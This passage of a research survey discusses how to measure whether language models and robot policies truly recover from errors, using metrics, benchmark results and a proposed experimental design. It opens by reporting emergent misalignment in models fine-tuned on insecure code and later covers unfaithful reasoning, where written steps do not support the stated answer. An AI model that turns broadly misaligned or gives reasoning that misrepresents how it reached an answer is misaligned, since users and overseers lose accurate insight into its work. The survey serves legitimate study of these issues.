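Betley and colleagues did not find similar misalignment when the user in the training examples explicitly asked for insecure code, for instance to teach a class. They suggest that the model responds to the apparent intent behind the code as well as the code itself. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) adds that models trained with this educational context still write insecure code about as often as models trained without it. Telling the model that it was helping with a cybersecurity class also brought back some of the misalignment.

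In those examples, the explanation comes before the bad code, whereas in a corrupted demonstration the correction comes after the error. When the model learns to write the error, nothing earlier in the text marks it as one. A correction after an unmasked error may therefore offer less protection than an explanation given in advance. Masking the error avoids this risk because the model then isn't directly trained to write it.

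## Testing whether recovery is real

Studies of recovery training mostly report how often the trained model completes its task, which can increase even if the model never recovers from an error. Training on corrupted data may teach a model to make fewer errors, and the corrupted data is often more varied or more difficult than the data it replaces. The protein-sequencing model, for example, became more accurate even though it rarely repaired an error. A test of recovery has to examine what the model does after an error.

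### What to measure

Five quantities help to separate recovery from other improvements:

- the first-attempt error rate, e: the share of steps the model gets wrong before any correction
- recognition: the share of wrong steps that the model signals as wrong
- correction of own errors, c: the share of its own wrong steps that the model goes on to put right
- correction of injected errors: the same share for errors that a program or another model supplied
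- false alarms, f: the share of right steps that the model signals as wrong

If a false alarm ends in a wrong step with probability d, the share of steps that are wrong in the end is

w = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)fd,

and the chance of getting all T steps of a task right is (1 − w)ᵀ. Recognition does not appear in the formula because a model can correct an error without announcing it, or announce it and then fail to correct it.

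Very different models can reach the same final accuracy. Suppose a careful model gets 2% of its steps wrong and never corrects an error. A repairing model gets 10% wrong but corrects 80% of errors, whoever made them. Neither raises false alarms. On a ten-step task where every step matters, they compare as follows:

| | Careful model | Repairing model |
|---|---|---|
| First-attempt error rate | 2% | 10% |
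| Errors corrected | 0% | 80% |
| Steps wrong in the end | 2% | 2% |
| Tasks completed | 82% | 82% |
| Tasks completed if corrections are blocked | 82% | 35% |
| Tasks completed after one injected error | 0% | 67% |

The two models would score the same on an ordinary test. The difference matters when an error comes from outside, such as when a user supplies a wrong figure. False alarms matter too. If the repairing model also flagged 5% of its correct steps as errors and replaced a fifth of those with wrong ones, it would complete only 75% of its tasks.

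A test with injected errors can also mislead. A third model might make as few errors as the careful one and correct 95% of injected errors but none of its own. It would complete 79% of tasks after an injected error, more than the repairing model. Wu and colleagues found a similar but smaller gap between injected and natural errors.

Researchers still inject errors because natural ones take more work to study. Measuring a correction rate to within about 5 points takes roughly 400 errors. If a model gets 2% of its steps wrong, it has to produce about 20,000 steps to make that many errors, and someone then has to find them.

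### Recognising an error and recovering from it

Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, tested recognition and recovery separately. They used 2,064 questions in science, mathematics and programming, and four kinds of unhelpful reasoning:

- uninformative: filler that contains nothing about the problem
- irrelevant: a model's reasoning about a different question
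- misdirecting: reasoning about a slightly altered question, such as finding p(6) instead of p(8)
- incorrect: a small model's reasoning about the right question, ending in a wrong answer

In the recognition test, a model read a question and some reasoning, then judged whether the reasoning was useful. In the recovery test, the model's own thinking began with the same reasoning, and the model had to continue from there. The main models were five versions of DeepSeek-R1-Distill, with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

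The large models identified irrelevant reasoning almost perfectly but often followed it when it appeared in their own reasoning. In the worst case, a model lost 92% of its normal accuracy. Larger models did no better when their reasoning began with a short irrelevant passage, and the smallest model then scored 1.3 times as high as the largest.

All the models had trouble recognising incorrect reasoning, and did worse at this than at solving the same questions from scratch. They were much better at approving correct reasoning. This suggests that they tend to approve anything that addresses the question, so a recognition score should be reported with a false-alarm rate. Yang and colleagues did not measure how often models needlessly reconsider correct reasoning while solving a problem.

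They also read 30 successes and 30 failures by the largest model after short irrelevant openings. In 16 of the successes, the model noticed that it was working on the wrong question. In nine, it returned to the right question only when it wrote its final response, and in five it reached the right answer by chance. In 28 of the failures, it carried on with the irrelevant topic.

Yet in 29 of the 30 failures, the model stopped to reconsider at least once. It was checking details of the wrong problem, so phrases such as "wait" are poor evidence of recovery.

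Prompting only partly restored the models' accuracy. Telling them to look out for mistakes changed it by −5 to +2 points. Adding "But wait, let me think again" after the unhelpful reasoning raised it by 15 to 34 points when that reasoning was incorrect or was a full-length misdirecting passage, but the models still reached at most about half their normal accuracy.

### The same error from the model and from a user

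A model may leave an error alone because it can't correct it or because it doesn't try. For *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui separated these explanations by placing the same error either in the model's own response or in the user's message. The blind spot is

1 − (accuracy after an error in the model's response) / (accuracy after the same error from the user).

If a model reaches the right answer 80% of the time when the user makes the error and 20% of the time when the error is in its own response, its blind spot is 75%. Across 14 models that answer without a separate reasoning stage, the average blind spot was 64.5%. The table shows their average accuracy on three sets of problems.

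| Problems | Error in the model's response | The same, followed by "Wait" | Error in the user's message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions, such as 1 + 1 | 50% | 96% | 91% |
| Grade-school mathematics with an inserted mistake | 18% | 80% | 88% |
| Harder mathematics with mistakes that language models had made | 20% | 50% | 62% |

The models could evidently correct many of these errors but didn't do so. In one example, the model's response already read "The answer is 3", and the model stopped there. Some of the blind spot may therefore come from stopping too early, which "Wait" prevents. But the benchmark contains only wrong answers, so it can't show how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a correct one.

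The blind spot is a ratio, so it can also shrink because a model gets worse at correcting users' errors. This happened to some extent when Tsui fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 reasoning records that contain corrections. Accuracy after a user's error fell from 80% to 68% on the trivial questions and from 65% to 56% on grade-school mathematics. However, the fine-tuning clearly taught the model to correct errors injected into its own response more often. Accuracy after those errors rose from 14% to 62% on the trivial questions, from 2% to 36% on grade-school mathematics, and from 2% to 23% on the harder mathematics.

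DeepSeek trained the R1-Distill models on 600,000 reasoning records that also contain corrections. According to *Self-Correction Bench*, two of these models had blind spots that were on average 84% smaller than those of the models they came from. This is compatible with their poor recovery in the tests by Yang and colleagues, because a small blind spot doesn't mean a model corrects most errors. On the harder mathematics, the 8-billion-parameter version had almost no blind spot, but it reached the right answer only 49% of the time, wherever the error appeared.

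The models did much worse on their own errors. Tsui collected mistakes that three small models had made and left uncorrected, then presented them as the user's. The models corrected only 4% to 11% of them. The problems differed from those in the main test, but the result fits the explanation that models tend to err on steps they can't do.

### Right answers with the error still standing

A model can also reach the right answer without repairing its written solution. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (Yee, Li et al., 2024) took correct solutions that GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B had written for word problems. It changed one important number in each solution, deleted everything after it and had the same model finish the solution.

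In one case, the altered text gives three spiders "3 x 8 = 22" legs. A model might redo the multiplication and write 24. It might also leave the 22 in place and then conclude that there are 24 legs. Yee and colleagues call the second response an unfaithful recovery, because the written reasoning doesn't support the answer. Three annotators sorted the responses by hand. On grade-school mathematics, the results were:

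| Model | Right answers | With a visible correction | Without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 79% | 52% | 27% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 70% | 3% | 66% |
| Llama 3 70B | 42% | 1% | 41% |

GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus are 9 points apart in final accuracy but 49 points apart in visible corrections. Yee and colleagues then replaced ten non-numerical characters in the earlier text with random ones. Claude's accuracy rose to 99%, but only 1% of its responses contained visible corrections. The typos may have led the model to treat the written solution as unreliable and work from the question instead.

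Recovery depended heavily on the size and position of the error. Llama 3 reached the right answer 32% of the time when the number was off by 1, and 79% when it was off by 101. GPT-4 succeeded 95% of the time after a wrongly copied number, 79% after a wrong calculation, and 26% when the wrong result had already appeared twice. A single recovery rate is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the errors. Natural errors may also differ from the ones tested. Of 74 faulty solutions GPT-4 wrote on its own, only seven contained the kind of calculation error used in the experiment.

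In *Fragile Thoughts*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) also found large differences between kinds of error. They tested 13 models, from 3 billion parameters to an assumed 1.5 trillion. For each kind of error, every model completed 100 problems both from a correct partial solution and from a damaged version of it. The loss is the difference in accuracy between the two.

| Damage to the partial solution | Loss of accuracy |
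|---|---|
| Calculation error | 50–60% in small models, much less in large ones |
| Wrong unit conversion | 20–30% even in the largest models |
| Skipped steps | 15% |
| Sycophancy | 7% in small models |
| Unnecessary extra steps | 0–6% |

Starting the model from a wrong partial solution in one version and a correct one in the other keeps the amount of existing text similar, but the correct one also gives the model a head start. The drop in performance therefore combines the harm from the error with the loss of that help. For Kim and colleagues' untrained model, the drop from a wrong partial solution was much larger when the baseline was a correct partial solution than when it was none.

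### Where in the attempt the test begins

The chance of recovery also depends on how much of a failed attempt the model has to keep. In *Inject a Turn, Not a Token*, Jeon, Cho and colleagues (2026) took Qwen3-4B's failed attempts at problems from the 2026 AIME and cut each one at ten evenly spaced points. The model wrote 16 new endings from each point, and the success rate at that point was the share of endings that reached the right answer.

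In the attempts shown, the success rate was high from early prefixes, then dropped sharply and stayed low, so the same model could look good or bad at recovery depending on where the test begins. A sharp drop also gives a rough idea of where an attempt went wrong without anyone labeling the error, although a rate based on 16 endings has a standard error of up to 12.5 percentage points.

The prefix and the new ending share one length limit, so a later cut leaves the model less room to finish, which may also contribute to the drop. The shared limit probably affected Jeon and colleagues' correction method, which chooses a cut, inserts the message "Resolve this concisely" as if from the user, and has the model continue. The method raised average accuracy from 37.1% to 55.3% across four models and six mathematics tests. But in a comparison on three of the models, doubling the length limit shrank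 its lead over the best alternative from 16.2 points to 4.9.

Adding "wait", "hmm", an instruction to try a different way or the word "turtle" to the model's own response barely changed its success rate, but putting the same text in a new user message raised it substantially. This agrees with Tsui's finding that models respond better to users' errors than to their own, but not with the large effect Tsui found for "Wait". Qwen3-4B was in its reasoning mode, and reasoning models already write such words often, so adding another may have had little effect.

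### Recovery tests for robots

A robot has to act from wherever it is, so it can't recover by ignoring its past mistakes. *RoboRecover* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents 2,000 situations in which a simulated robot has gone off course, half in the simulator LIBERO and half in RoboTwin, with 200 from each set aside for testing. To test a policy, a program replays the recorded actions up to a chosen point, and the policy then tries to finish the original task.

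The RoboTwin situations are all natural deviations from failed runs. The LIBERO test set has three sources:

- natural deviations from the failed runs of several policies (42 situations)
- action-perturbed deviations, where a program added random movements during the first 150 steps (127)
- human-built deviations, where an operator steered the robot into rare kinds of trouble and then completed the task (31)

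To check that recovery was possible but not trivial, Li and colleagues had four policies attempt each situation five times and kept the situations with 2 to 18 successes in the 20 attempts. They also checked that the replay put the gripper and objects within 2 millimetres of their original positions.

They then tested six policies on each simulator. The LIBERO success rates were:

| Policy | Normal start | All deviations | Natural | Action-perturbed | Human-built |
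|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 85.2% | 37.8% | 48.6% | 32.6% | 44.5% |
| π0.5 | 94.2% | 64.4% | 58.1% | 65.0% | 70.3% |
| Being-H0.5 | 91.7% | 46.8% | 55.7% | 45.8% | 38.7% |
| UnifoLM | 98.8% | 48.0% | 59.5% | 43.6% | 50.3% |
| Cosmos-Policy | 97.8% | 52.1% | 70.5% | 48.0% | 43.9% |
| Fast-WAM | 96.8% | 54.0% | 67.1% | 52.8% | 41.3% |

UnifoLM performed best from a normal start, but π0.5 recovered much more often. So UnifoLM resembles the careful model in the earlier example, although the benchmark doesn't count first errors directly. On RoboTwin, LingBot-VA scored highest on both tests, with 83.8% from a normal start and 59.5% after a deviation.

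The selection of situations explains much of why π0.5 scores lower in the column for natural deviations than it does on artificial ones. Twelve of the 42 natural situations came from π0.5's own failed runs, and it recovered from those only 30% of the time. On the other 30 it succeeded 69% of the time, ahead of Cosmos-Policy at 62%. None of the 42 came from Cosmos-Policy's failures.

Policies in RoboTwin also recovered from their own failures only 15% to 20% of the time, while the best other policy for each set of failures recovered 58% to 70% of the time. The lower rates understate how often a policy corrects its own errors, because Li and colleagues discarded deviations that the policy went on to correct. Tsui's collection of uncorrected errors has the same bias.

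Li and colleagues also trained a version of π0.5 on recoveries by other policies, in situations where π0.5 usually failed. This version took control for 30 steps and then returned control to the original. Success on the LIBERO deviations rose from 64.4% to 71.2%. Letting the original policy start 30 steps earlier, before the deviation had fully developed, raised success to 74.0% without any further training. They did not test a version trained on the same amount of ordinary data, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the recovery examples.

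### What a decisive comparison would include

Most of these tests used models that had not been trained on deliberately corrupted data. Yee and colleagues, and Aravindan and Kejriwal, tested ordinary models, and Jeon and colleagues measured prefixes on an ordinary reasoning model. Yang and colleagues' models and Tsui's fine-tuned model had learned from reasoning that contained natural corrections. In *RoboRecover*, the researchers gave recovery training only to the 30-step controller. Wu and colleagues tested models trained on injected errors, and Kim and colleagues tested models trained on wrong openings, but neither study measured all five quantities.

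A decisive comparison could work as follows:

1. Train copies of one model with equal computation on clean examples, on harder or more varied clean examples, and on corrupted examples.
2. Record the first error in every attempt, including attempts that eventually succeed, and cut the attempt immediately after it.
3. Have every copy continue from every copy's errors, from injected errors, and from correct prefixes of the same length.
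4. Count recognition, correction, final success and needless changes to right steps separately.
5. Block corrections and measure how far ordinary task success falls.

Exchanging errors between copies matters because a model that makes fewer errors is left with the hardest ones. Suppose a model corrects half of its 60 easy errors and 10% of its 40 hard ones, for an overall correction rate of 34%. If training eliminates the easy errors and the model now corrects 15% of the hard ones, its overall rate falls to 15% even though it has improved in both respects.

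Blocking corrections is simplest when the model marks them with a special token, as when Zhang, Chi and colleagues suppressed the reset token in their safety experiment. In ordinary text, a model can correct itself in many ways, and suppressing a few phrases may not stop it. For robots, *RoboRecover* already provides identical situations for different policies. Researchers could use these to compare two copies of a policy, one trained on clean demonstrations and the other on corrupted ones, as long as they also kept the deviations that policies corrected on their own.
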